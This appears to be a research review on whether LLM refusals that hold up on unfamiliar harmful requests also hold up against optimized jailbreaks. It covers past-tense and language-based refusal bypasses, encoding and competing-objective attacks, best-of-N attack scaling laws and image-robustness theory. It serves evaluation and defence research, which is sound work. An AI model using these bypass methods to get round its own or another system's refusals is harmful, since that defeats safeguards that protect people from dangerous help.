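# Refusing new harmful requests and resisting optimized attacks: one kind of robustness or two?

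## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, and some of what they learn could help a person make a weapon, commit fraud or break into a computer network. Developers therefore train the models to refuse, or decline, requests for such help. This stage of development is called refusal training, and it uses examples of harmful requests paired with refusals.

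Refusals fail in two situations. In the first, a person asks for something harmful in a way that training did not cover, without trying to trick the model, and the model answers. In the second, an attacker tries prompt after prompt to find one that works (a "jailbreak"). Sending a model a few thousand unfamiliar requests takes little effort, while a thorough search for jailbreaks takes far more and has no natural end. Testers would therefore like to know how far success with unfamiliar requests carries over to determined attackers, and whether it can substitute for that search.

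### How refusal training works and where it runs out

Refusal training starts from a model that can already predict text and follow instructions. Developers show it harmful requests with refusals attached and adjust its weights to make refusing more likely, or they let it answer and reward the answers that human raters or other models prefer. Some also attack the model during training and train it on the attacks that worked, which is called adversarial training. The examples cover a tiny part of the ways people can ask. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) point out in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* that no developer can include every rewording, so the approach depends on the model generalizing from a few examples of each kind of harm. Models often do generalize to wordings they weren't trained on.

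A trained refusal is only one layer of protection. OpenAI's *path to astra*, which describes the safeguards around its GPT-6 Astra model, also lists classifiers (separate systems that screen for dangerous content) and offline detection of misuse. A model on its own can therefore behave quite differently from the product that contains it.

That difference shows up when a request is new in topic. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, running without the classifiers, that rarely refused one narrow kind of harmful biology request. Earlier models in the same configuration had not shown this gap. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every such request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused them all along, so the gap was in the early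 model variant, not in the product. Too little training on these requests would produce such a gap, though other causes could too.

Wording can matter as much as topic. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion put harmful requests into the past tense, trying up to 20 rewordings of each, the share that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered rose from 1% to 88%. Language matters too. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, measures the share of a model's English refusals that disappears when the same harmful requests are made in another language. If *R*(EN) is the refusal rate in English and *R*(L) the rate in language L, the loss is 1 − *R*(L)/*R*(EN). For Igala, a Nigerian language, the loss is 0.55. At that rate, a model that refused 90 of 100 requests in English would refuse about 40 of them in Igala.

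A request can also be new in its format, such as encoded text instead of plain sentences, or in its conversational setting. Anthropic found in its 2026 safety evaluations of Claude Fable 5.1 that the model gave a harmless answer to 99.3% of single messages posing a risk of suicide or self-harm, but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% (±14 points) of longer conversations on the subject. Both figures are for the model without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product places before every conversation. With the consumer product's prompt, the rate for conversations rose to 94%. Part of the drop from 99.3% to 60% probably comes from stricter grading, since a conversation passes only if the model behaves well throughout.

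*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for why refusals fail, and most later work starts from them. The first is *mismatched generalization*. A model's general training covers far more kinds of input than its refusal training, so the model understands some inputs well enough to act on them but has never learned to refuse them. The paper's clearest example is encoded text, because large models learn common encodings from the internet, while refusal data probably contains none. The second is *competing objectives*, in which safety training does cover the input but other training goals override it. Developers also train models to follow instructions and to continue text plausibly, and a prompt can set those goals against refusal so that the model complies with a request it reliably refuses when asked plainly.

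The answer depends heavily on which mechanism causes most of the failures. An honest user who writes in Igala can hit a gap in training coverage by accident. A conflict between goals is more often set up deliberately, but not always. Anthropic's reviewers found its model slightly more willing than its predecessor to voice an extremist persona when the request was framed as an academic or historical exercise, and a real student might frame it that way. If gaps in coverage explained every failure, wider training coverage should help against both accidents and attacks. But if jailbreaks mostly exploit competing goals, a model could refuse every unfamiliar harmful request made in plain words and still give in to a patient attacker.

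Wei and colleagues tested their account by using it to design attacks, which succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts they tried on leading models of 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The two mechanisms are therefore good guides to where models fail. Saying that they cause the failures is a stronger claim, and two years later *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the coverage explanation by combining techniques that a model can resist individually.

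### Two risks

Identifying either kind of failure requires a judge, *J*. The judge is a person or a model that compares an answer with the underlying harmful request and returns 1 if the answer gives the harmful help requested and 0 otherwise. The model under test is *f*.

*Shift risk* is the probability of a harmful answer to a request drawn from a new distribution *Q*:

$$\text{shift risk}(f, Q) = \Pr_{x \sim Q}\,[\,J(x, f(x)) = 1\,]$$

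*Q* might be the harmful questions that Igala speakers would send, or those that come up forty messages into a conversation. It is a shift because *Q* differs from the distribution of the training requests. Nobody has chosen *Q* by looking for requests on which *f* fails.

*Adversarial risk at budget k* is the share of harmful requests for which an attacker with *k* attempts gets at least one harmful answer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, formalize it as a chain: for each harmful request the attacker writes a prompt, the model answers, the judge scores the answer against the original request, and the attack on that request counts as a success if any one of the attempts scores 1. For *m* harmful requests and an attacker *A*,

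$$\text{adversarial risk}_k(f, A) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Pr[\text{at least one of } A\text{'s } k \text{ attempts on request } i \text{ scores } 1]$$

This number can only rise as *k* grows, and it depends on the attacker as well as the model. Feng and colleagues found that an attack making simple changes to the text did worse than a rival method against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini when each had one attempt, but better when each had fifteen. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a named attacker and a budget.

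Adversarial risk is the same as ordinary shift risk on a set of requests if the attacker gets a single attempt and forwards each request unchanged. The two differ once the attacker can choose what to send. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) combines both elements in its loss function. It takes the worst loss over a set of permitted changes to each prompt, then averages these worst cases over a distribution of prompts. A developer can reduce the worst-case loss around its training prompts and still have a model that does badly on prompts from a different distribution.

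Neither risk is easy to measure. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare attacks on language models with the older problem of attacks on image classifiers. Researchers studying image classifiers commonly allowed the attacker to change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, then counted the misclassified images. With language models, almost any text is a permitted attack, and whether an answer is harmful is partly a matter of opinion. Many automatic judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is useless. Shift risk is also hard to measure because training data may span nearly the whole internet and developers rarely publish it, so a tester can seldom be certain that a request is new to the model.

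A model could also bring both risks to zero by refusing everything. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. For example, a model might decline to help someone recovering from an eating disorder plan regular meals because the subject resembles the harmful requests in its training. Anthropic tests for over-refusal with benign questions in the same 16 policy areas and seven languages as its harmful ones. Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign questions without a system prompt and 0.34% with the consumer product's prompt, while that prompt raised the share of harmless answers to harmful requests from 94.67% to 99.53%. That was a good tradeoff, but others may not be, so an improvement in either risk means little without the over-refusal rate.

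### The ladder of tests

Between a plain question and a full attack lie several kinds of test, which form a rough ladder.

| Test | What the tester sends | What shaped the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Direct new request | A harmful request as an ordinary user would put it, on a topic or in a setting that training did not cover | Nothing beyond the wish for an answer |
| Reworded request | A known harmful request after a routine change of tense, vocabulary, language or format | A rule that the tester chose in advance |
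| Fixed attack prompt | An attack written in advance, the same text for every model | A search against some other model |
| One-shot persuasion | An argument for granting this particular request, sent once | General knowledge of what sways models |
| Adaptive search | Many attempts, each drawing on the target's earlier answers, internals or defenses | The target itself |

A direct new request measures shift risk, and an adaptive search measures adversarial risk. The tests between them are ambiguous, especially the fixed attack prompt, which somebody optimized against a different model. For a model released later, a collection of such prompts is one more unfamiliar distribution, fixed in advance. But somebody selected the prompts for making a similar model fail, and models with similar training may share weaknesses. How well the prompts transfer between models varies enormously. Andriushchenko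 and Flammarion sent two OpenAI models a set of attack prompts that other researchers had optimized against Vicuna, a small open model. The prompts succeeded on 47% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and on 1% of those to the newer GPT-4o.

Even within one comparison, a fixed prompt can test different things in different models. For the fixed set in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote the prompts after being instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Two of Astra's predecessors refused less often than Astra did, which OpenAI calls expected given how the prompts were made. The test resembles a real attack on the older models, but for Astra it is closer to a test of unfamiliar input. Even then the input is only partly unfamiliar, because only half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training data. Similarly, in the cyber jailbreak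 results in *path to astra*, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, but the meaning of that gap depends on whether the attackers practised on Sol or on neither model.

One-shot persuasion is ambiguous in a different way, because the persuader adapts to the request but never sees how the target responds. Retries make the ladder's levels even harder to tell apart, since a tester who rewords one request twenty times and keeps the best result has already carried out a small search. The system card's multi-turn test clearly belongs at the top, because its attackers read the model's answers and change strategy as they go. When attackers get *n* attempts, OpenAI credits the model only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all *n*.

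### What "the same" could mean

Someone who says that resisting new requests and resisting attacks are the same thing may be making any of three claims.

Whether an attack is a distribution shift is a matter of definition. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) counts it as one. An attacker's edits to a text produce a shifted distribution around the original, so the survey groups robustness to attack with robustness to new genres and new groups of writers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) likewise counts adversarial examples among the shifts that language models face in use. *LSR* instead separates jailbreaks, which it treats as tied to particular prompts and patchable in principle, from a structural weakness in how safety training spreads across languages. That distinction fits a fixed attack prompt better than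 an attacker who writes a new one after every patch. But the broad definition settles little either, because it covers both the questions Igala speakers ask, which stay the same when a developer retrains the model, and an adaptive attacker's prompts, which change in response.

Another claim is that, across many models, those with low shift risk also tend to have low adversarial risk. If this is true, a tester could rank models by whichever risk is easier to measure. The correlation would not show that either kind of robustness produces the other, since a developer with a large safety staff may work hard on both.

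The remaining claim is that the two are coupled, so that changing one in a given model changes the other. Testing this requires an intervention, such as training the model to refuse in Igala and measuring whether adaptive attacks then succeed less often. The attacks might succeed just as often, even if models that refuse well in Igala generally resist attacks too. On older language tasks, Li and colleagues report that methods that improve results on one kind of unfamiliar data sometimes improve results on another kind and sometimes worsen them.

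Logic alone guarantees only a one-way link between the two. If a model never gives a harmful answer to any input in a set *S*, its shift risk is zero for every distribution that draws only from *S*, because an average of zeros is zero. But low shift risk under one distribution doesn't rule out a successful attack. Suppose *S* holds a million prompts, and exactly one of them elicits a harmful answer, every time it is used. A uniform random draw picks that prompt once in a million times, so the model looks almost perfectly safe, but an attacker who has found the prompt can succeed at will.

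The valid direction applies only when *S* contains the new requests. Resistance to every possible string added to an English question implies nothing about questions in Igala. Nor can anyone check every input in a set as large as the possible prompts to a language model. In practice, a tester knows only that an attacker stopped after *k* failed attempts, and the next one might have worked.

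## Theory linking average failures to worst-case failures

In the million-prompt example, the one bad prompt has no connection to the other 999,999, so the average doesn't help locate it. Real models' errors may be less arbitrary. If they follow a regular pattern, a model's failure rate on random inputs could indicate how close the nearest failure is. Researchers first worked out this idea for image classifiers, programs that assign labels to pictures, and their results are the best theoretical case for treating the two kinds of robustness as one.

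### Noise and nearby errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that a classifier's mistakes on randomly corrupted pictures and its mistakes under attack have a common source. Both depend on its error set, which is all the inputs it labels wrongly. The share of randomly corrupted copies of a picture that the classifier gets wrong measures how much of the space around the picture the error set fills. An attacker looks for the point in the error set nearest to the picture.

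The noise in this work is Gaussian: each pixel value shifts by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. Let μ be the share of noisy copies of a picture that the classifier gets wrong, and *d* the straight-line distance from the clean picture to the nearest error. For a linear classifier, which divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary, μ determines *d* exactly:

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

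Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. The formula holds because only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can move a picture across it, and that part is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If it exceeds *d* in 1% of draws, *d* must equal 2.33σ.

Ford and colleagues work an example with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, which puts the nearest error at a distance of about 0.23. That distance doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but the typical length of the noise does. It is σ√*n* in *n* dimensions, or 0.17 in three dimensions. The small color photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, have 3,072 values each, so a typical noisy copy lies about 5.54 from the original. A classifier that gets 99% of those noisy copies right therefore has an error more than 20 times closer to the original than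 a typical noisy copy is. The gap is this large because nearly all of the noise's length runs parallel to the boundary, whereas an attacker can move straight toward it.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the formula may not hold for them. Ford and colleagues tested several networks by measuring the noise level that produced 1% errors for each test picture. They then ran an attack that follows the network's gradients (the directions in which small changes affect its output most) and recorded the nearest error it found. Most pictures fell close to the line that the linear formula predicts, but individual pictures can deviate more. For one photograph of a panda, the formula predicted that the nearest version mislabeled as a miniature poodle would be at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, the attack found an error at 0.024.

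The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends part of the argument to boundaries of any shape. It implies that, among all error sets containing a given share of the noisy copies, one with a flat edge keeps the typical noisy copy farthest from an error. If a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies must lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the classifier's design. Only making fewer errors in noise can raise that maximum distance. But the theorem applies to noisy copies, and a clean picture could sit farther from the nearest error, so the evidence for the link in clean pictures comes from the measurements.

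If the two kinds of error are so closely linked, training against one should reduce the other, and Ford and colleagues found that it did. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training and training on noisy images each increased both the amount of noise a model could tolerate and its distance from the nearest error. Noise training improved noise tolerance more, and adversarial training improved distance more. Both methods also raised average accuracy on a benchmark of 15 corruptions such as blur and pixelation. Several published defenses that other researchers had already broken also failed to improve accuracy in noise, so a quick test on random noise would have exposed them.

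However, both kinds of training made models worse on fog and contrast changes. At the most severe contrast change, the ordinary model was 85.7% accurate and the adversarially trained one 55.3%. An adversarially trained model for handwritten digits also resisted small attacks without becoming more robust to noise, because its decision boundary was far from flat. So the case for a single phenomenon is good for random noise and weaker for other shifts, even within image classification.

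### Replacing distance with repeated attempts

A request to a language model can't be moved 0.23 units toward a boundary, as a picture can. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request on one attempt and give a harmful answer to the same request on the next. An attacker can keep trying, and the number of attempts plays the role that distance plays for pictures.

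Let *p* be the probability that one attempt at a given harmful request succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*, so

$$\Pr[\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}] = 1-(1-p)^k$$

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this formula against jailbreaking data for Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 models. The formula fit the results for individual harmful prompts well.

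When the attacker resends each request unchanged, shift risk is the average of *p* over the requests. This average doesn't show how *p* varies between requests, which can matter more than the average itself. The table compares three hypothetical models that all give harmful answers to 1% of new requests on a single attempt.

| How the 1% is spread | After 1 attempt | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
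|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has *p* = 0.01 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| *p* varies smoothly and is close to zero for most requests | 1% | 40% | 73% |
| 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |

(The middle row assumes that *p* follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, with parameters 0.4 and 39.6.)

The top and bottom rows are the extremes. Because 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ* rises steeply at first and then flattens as *p* grows, spreading the same average unevenly across requests always lowers the attacker's overall success. A shift risk of μ is therefore compatible with any success rate from μ to 1 − (1 − μ)*ᵏ*, or from 1% to 63% when μ is 1% and the attacker makes 100 attempts. A model with a higher shift risk can also hold up better against repeated attempts. For example, a model that always answers the same 5% of harmful requests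 and never answers the others has five times the shift risk of the model in the top row, but after 100 attempts per request the attacker succeeds on 5% of requests against it and 63% against the top-row model.

A tester who sends each request once can't distinguish the three models. Sending each request a hundred times would distinguish them easily, without any skill at jailbreaking. This favors simple tests, provided the tester records more than an average.

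### Success curves and forecasts

Real models resemble the middle row. For any single prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts accumulate. Yet when Hughes and colleagues attacked several leading models with repeated random variations of each prompt, they found that success over a whole benchmark improved much more slowly, following a power law:

$$-\log(\text{average success after } k \text{ attempts}) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

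Once attacks have succeeded on most requests, the left side is roughly the share of requests on which every attempt has failed. With *b* = 0.4, for example, ten times as many attempts would reduce that share from 20% to about 8%.

Schaeffer and colleagues explain why the chance of withstanding every attempt falls quickly for each request but slowly on average across requests. After many attempts, only requests with a tiny *p* remain, and each further tenfold increase in attempts reaches a still more resistant group. They prove that a power law with exponent *b* appears when the density of *p* near zero behaves like *p* raised to the power *b* − 1, and, under mild conditions, only then. This also explains why attacks on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, succeeded faster than any power law would allow. The attackers broke it on every prompt within their budget, so there was no group of very resistant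 requests to slow the curve.

Developers can use these regularities to forecast how often attacks will succeed after many attempts. Feng and colleagues assume that *p* follows a Beta distribution, which yields a power law, and fit the distribution to results from 100 attempts per request. Their forecasts of success after 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They warn that the fitted curve may change if the set of requests changes.

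A developer releasing a model may care less about average success than about the worst request among the millions that users will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how bad that request will be from a much smaller test. They measure *p* for each test request, keep the ten highest values, and transform each into −log(−log *p*). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that the transformed values should lie roughly on a straight line plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. Extending the line gives a forecast for the top request in 10,000 or 100,000.

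To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances, then compared forecasts from small samples with the results from larger ones. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast of *p* was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, the forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for an alternative method that fitted the whole distribution instead of its extremes. The extremes evidently contain information about rare failures that is missing from the rest of the distribution.

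This method extends average-case testing only partway toward the worst case, because it assumes that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues modeled attackers who don't adapt, and they point out that real ones may adjust their queries to the model. A developer could accurately forecast the worst result from a million ordinary requests and still have no estimate of the risk from an attacker who reads the refusals and rewrites the requests.

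The shape of the curve is in dispute even for attackers who only repeat themselves. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) attacked open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters with up to 10,000 random variations of each of 400 harmful prompts. The exponent changed with the number of attempts, rising in one model from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. Biroli proposes that *p* follows roughly a log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely resistant requests than a power law needs. On two models, log-normal forecasts from 100 attempts to 10,000 typically missed the share of unbroken requests by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 2 for the Beta method.

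The disagreement matters in practice because, if the exponent rises with effort, a power law fitted to a short test will understate what a long attack achieves. Halder and colleagues reported that success eventually switches from a power law to exponential growth. Biroli attributes this switch to the benchmark's finite number of prompts. Once attacks have succeeded on all but the hardest prompt, the curve for the whole benchmark becomes the curve for that prompt, which is exponential.

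The new evidence also has weaknesses. Most of the variations in these experiments were made by adding noise to the model's internal representation of the words, which an ordinary user cannot do, although a check with altered characters gave similar results. The main automatic judge was also unreliable. In a human audit of one model, only 14% of the answers it had flagged were harmful, but the drift in the exponent reappeared with a stricter judge. Nobody in this debate questions the formula for a single request, but they disagree about how many requests are nearly unbreakable, which is hard to establish from a few hundred prompts.

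### When resisting attacks makes a model worse on new data

In the theory covered so far, low average risk at worst leaves adversarial risk uncertain. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) go further in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, arguing that improving one kind of robustness can damage the other.

Their argument turns on spurious features, which go with the right answer in the training data without determining it. In photographs of birds, a watery background is a spurious feature of waterbirds, and the bird's own shape is a core feature. Moayeri and colleagues study a linear model that predicts a number *Y* from a list of features *X* by giving each feature a weight, with θ as the list of weights. An attacker may add any change δ whose size is at most ε. Adversarial training then minimizes the average squared error after the worst permitted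 change:

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2\Big]$$

For normally distributed data they prove that this equals

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)=c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\,\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_*\big)^2,\qquad c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi},\quad c_2=1-c_1^2$$

where σ_θ² is the model's ordinary squared error without an attack. With ε = 0 the expression reduces to that ordinary error. With an attacker present, training also penalizes ‖θ‖_*, a measure of how large the weights are, and the kind of attack determines which measure applies.

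If the attack limits the total change summed over all features (ℓ₁), the penalty depends on the largest single weight. If it limits the straight-line length of the change (ℓ₂), the penalty depends on the straight-line length of the weight vector. Suppose a spurious feature almost always equals the core feature, so a model can predict almost equally well with a weight of 1 on the core feature or ½ on each. Sharing the weight cuts the ℓ₁ penalty from 1 to 0.5 and the ℓ₂ penalty from 1 to about 0.71, so adversarial training favors the model that uses the spurious feature. An attacker can apply the whole allowed change to the core feature if the model uses only that feature, but must divide the change if the model uses both.

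The result is different for an ℓ∞ attack, which limits only the largest change to any one feature. The attacker can change every feature by that maximum at once, so the penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the example, that sum is 1 whether or not the model splits the weight between the core and spurious features, so using the spurious feature doesn't reduce the penalty. But if the spurious feature's values are three times as large as the core feature's, a weight of 1/6 on it has the same effect as ½ did before, and the sum drops to about 0.67. This matches simulations by Moayeri and colleagues, in which ℓ∞ training increased reliance on spurious features only when those features had the larger scale.

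They then examined twenty image classifiers adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The classifiers covered two network designs, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ attacks, and five attack sizes for each. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures somewhat, so Moayeri and colleagues compared accuracy on shifted pictures with accuracy on ordinary ones, an adjustment similar in purpose to effective robustness. On ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as noise and blur, the ratio of the two accuracies was about the same for all the models. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unfamiliar settings and at odd angles, the adversarially trained models did worse than their ordinary accuracy would suggest.

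Tests that change only the background suggest that this happens because adversarially trained models often rely more on backgrounds than ordinary models do. ImageNet-9 contains objects cut out of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random one. Random backgrounds reduced accuracy more for nine of the ten ℓ₂-trained models and five of the ten ℓ∞-trained models than for ordinary models. One ℓ₂-trained model had a relative loss of 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart. On Waterbirds, where 95% of the training pictures show a bird on its usual background, all ten ℓ₂ models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models lost more accuracy than ordinary models when the background didn't match the bird.

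These results fit with most of what Ford and colleagues found. Noise and blur damage an object and its background together, so a model that relies on the background loses no extra accuracy. It does lose extra accuracy when a shift separates the object from its usual background. Whether adversarial training helps with new data therefore depends on how that data differs from the training data.

Moayeri and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They added a faint color tint to CIFAR-10 images that correlated with certain classes, trained models on them, and attacked the models on test images with the same tint. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the better the models withstood the attack. A spurious feature can therefore help a model resist attacks as long as the data distribution doesn't change. Refusal could have a similar weakness if a model relied on alarming vocabulary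 to recognize harmful requests and adversarial training strengthened that reliance. Such a model might resist many attacks but still answer a harmful request that was blandly worded, though experiments on images can't show that language models work this way.

A follow-up by Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that the tradeoff holds only under certain conditions. They consider data with two features, a core one that always matches the label and a spurious one that matches it with probability ζ. A feature's separability is how far apart the two classes lie on that feature relative to the scatter within each class. Full adversarial training is hard to analyze because the attack changes at every step, so they instead train one classifier on clean data, use it to generate a single set of attacked examples, and train a second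 classifier on those. They then test the second classifier on data in which the spurious feature does not predict the label.

When the spurious correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate than the core feature, training against either ℓ₂ or ℓ∞ attacks reduced accuracy on the shifted data, as in the earlier work. But with a moderate correlation, training against small ℓ∞ attacks improved accuracy over a wide range of separabilities. It also improved accuracy under a strong correlation if the core feature was easier to separate. Training against ℓ₂ attacks brought no consistent gain. Wang and colleagues found similar patterns with standard adversarial training, but only for linear classifiers on artificial data with two features. They used artificial data because separability is hard to measure in real images. That difficulty also makes it hard to predict whether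 a given model will gain or lose accuracy.

### A guarantee for one new distribution

Another branch of theory deals with new data directly. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, ask when a classifier trained on one distribution, the source *S*, will work on another, the target *T*. If refusal amounts to sorting requests into harmful and harmless, *S* might be the English requests used in training and *T* the requests of Igala speakers. For any classifier *h* in the class under consideration,

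$$\text{error}_T(h)\;\le\;\text{error}_S(h)+\tfrac12\,\text{div}(S,T)+\lambda$$

Two classifiers may disagree with each other at different rates on the source and the target. The divergence, div(*S*, *T*), is twice the largest difference between those rates for any pair of classifiers in the class. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier in the class can achieve.

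To prove the bound, let *h\** be the classifier that achieves λ. On the target, *h* can be wrong only where *h\** is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

Suppose a model misclassifies 1% of training-like requests, the divergence is 0.06 and λ is 2%. Its error on the new distribution is then at most 1% + 3% + 2% = 6%. A developer could estimate the divergence from unlabeled requests by checking how well a classifier can tell new requests from training-like ones. Estimates from a finite sample require an added margin for error, which grows with the flexibility of the class of classifiers and would be very large for modern neural networks. The bound is more useful for understanding than for certifying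 a particular chatbot. It implies that good refusals should carry over to new requests when the classifiers cannot easily tell those requests from training-like ones and one rule works for both.

That reassurance depends on specifying *T* in advance, but an attacker chooses it afterwards. In the million-prompt example, the attacker would put all of *T*'s weight on the one bad prompt, where the error is 100%. The inequality still holds, but its right side must now be at least 100%, with at least 99 percentage points coming from half the divergence plus λ, so the bound is useless. Measuring the divergence for Igala and a hundred other languages wouldn't help, because a guarantee against an attacker who searches for failures must cover every distribution the attacker could construct, including those that put all their weight on a single prompt.

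### What does not carry over to text

The argument from noise requires a way to measure distance between inputs, and researchers have not agreed on one for text. Counting changed characters would place a request far from its translation into Igala, although both ask for the same thing, and would place a harmless question close to a dangerous one that differs by a word. A distance based on meaning would reverse both results, but it would depend on the model used to compute it. Ford and colleagues could assume that a slightly altered picture keeps its correct label, but a slightly altered request may no longer be harmful. Language models do represent words as lists of numbers, so researchers can measure distances between them and add Gaussian noise. However, most points in that space don't correspond to any text a user could type, so an attacker may be unable to trigger a nearby error.

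The repeated-attempt formula doesn't need a distance, but it applies only to an attacker who learns nothing from earlier attempts. Rossolini (2026) tested random attempts on pictures in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, applying up to 700,000 random changes to each picture and counting a failure if any of them caused an error. Attacks that followed the gradient fooled the classifiers on far more pictures with changes of the same size, and random changes did as well only when they were large. The difference is extreme in the linear example, where the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. Random noise with that typical length in 3,072 dimensions would reach the boundary only on a draw about 55 standard deviations from the mean.

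The stronger attack also found more isolated errors, so its success was less informative about ordinary random failures. Rossolini took the direction in which each attack had succeeded and sampled random changes biased slightly toward it. On a standard ImageNet classifier, a simple one-step attack succeeded on 93% of pictures, and 9.4% of the random changes biased toward its directions also caused errors. A twenty-step attack succeeded on nearly every picture, but only 1.5% of the random changes biased toward its directions caused errors.

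An attacker who reads each of a language model's refusals and revises the next prompt also has no fixed chance *p* of success per attempt. Suppose that *p* starts at 0.01 and doubles with each revision. The attacker then has an 82% chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts, compared with 7% for seven independent attempts at 0.01. Both attackers have the same chance of success on the first attempt, and no measurement of average failures shows how quickly feedback will raise *p*.

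## Large comparisons of image classifiers

Researchers can also study the link between the two kinds of robustness by measuring both in many models. Image classifiers suit this approach because hundreds are publicly available, and researchers can test them all on the same pictures and under the same attacks. According to *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), most earlier benchmarks concentrated on attacks and rarely examined natural shifts alongside them. The main comparisons date from 2020 to 2024, so newer classifiers have overtaken the ones they tested, but their methods remain useful.

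### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. Ordinary training produced 78 of the classifiers, another 86 had some treatment meant to make them robust, such as adversarial training, and most of the rest were trained on far more data. Some tests used unmodified photographs from new sources, such as ImageNetV2, a newer set collected by following ImageNet's original procedure. Other tests altered existing photographs with corruptions such as noise and fog, or with attacks computed from the classifier's gradients. The attacks were fairly weak. Those with a per-pixel limit could change each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range, compared with the more usual 8/255.

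Better classifiers tend to do better on every test, so raw accuracy is a poor measure of robustness. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model whose accuracy falls from 80% on ordinary pictures to 75% on shifted ones, and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted pictures, but it loses 14 points and the first loses only 5. To separate robustness from general skill, they fitted a trend line, β, to the models with ordinary training. The line predicts a model's accuracy on shifted pictures from its accuracy on ordinary ones, and effective robustness is the difference between the actual and predicted values:

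$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on ordinary pictures and acc₂ is accuracy on shifted ones. If the line predicts 69% for the first model in the example and 83% for the second, then ρ is +6 points for the first and −7 points for the second.

The trend is close to a straight line only after a logit transformation, which replaces an accuracy *p* with ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On that scale, an improvement from 90% to 99% is about as large as one from 99% to 99.9%, because each removes nine-tenths of the errors.

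A treatment can raise ρ and still make a model less accurate on both sets of pictures. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, τ, which is how much the treatment changes the model's accuracy on shifted pictures. A useful treatment should raise both ρ and τ.

### How well resistance to attack predicted performance on new pictures

Among models with ordinary training, ImageNet accuracy predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly. Resistance to attack added almost nothing to the prediction. Across the remaining models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness to attack and 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions.

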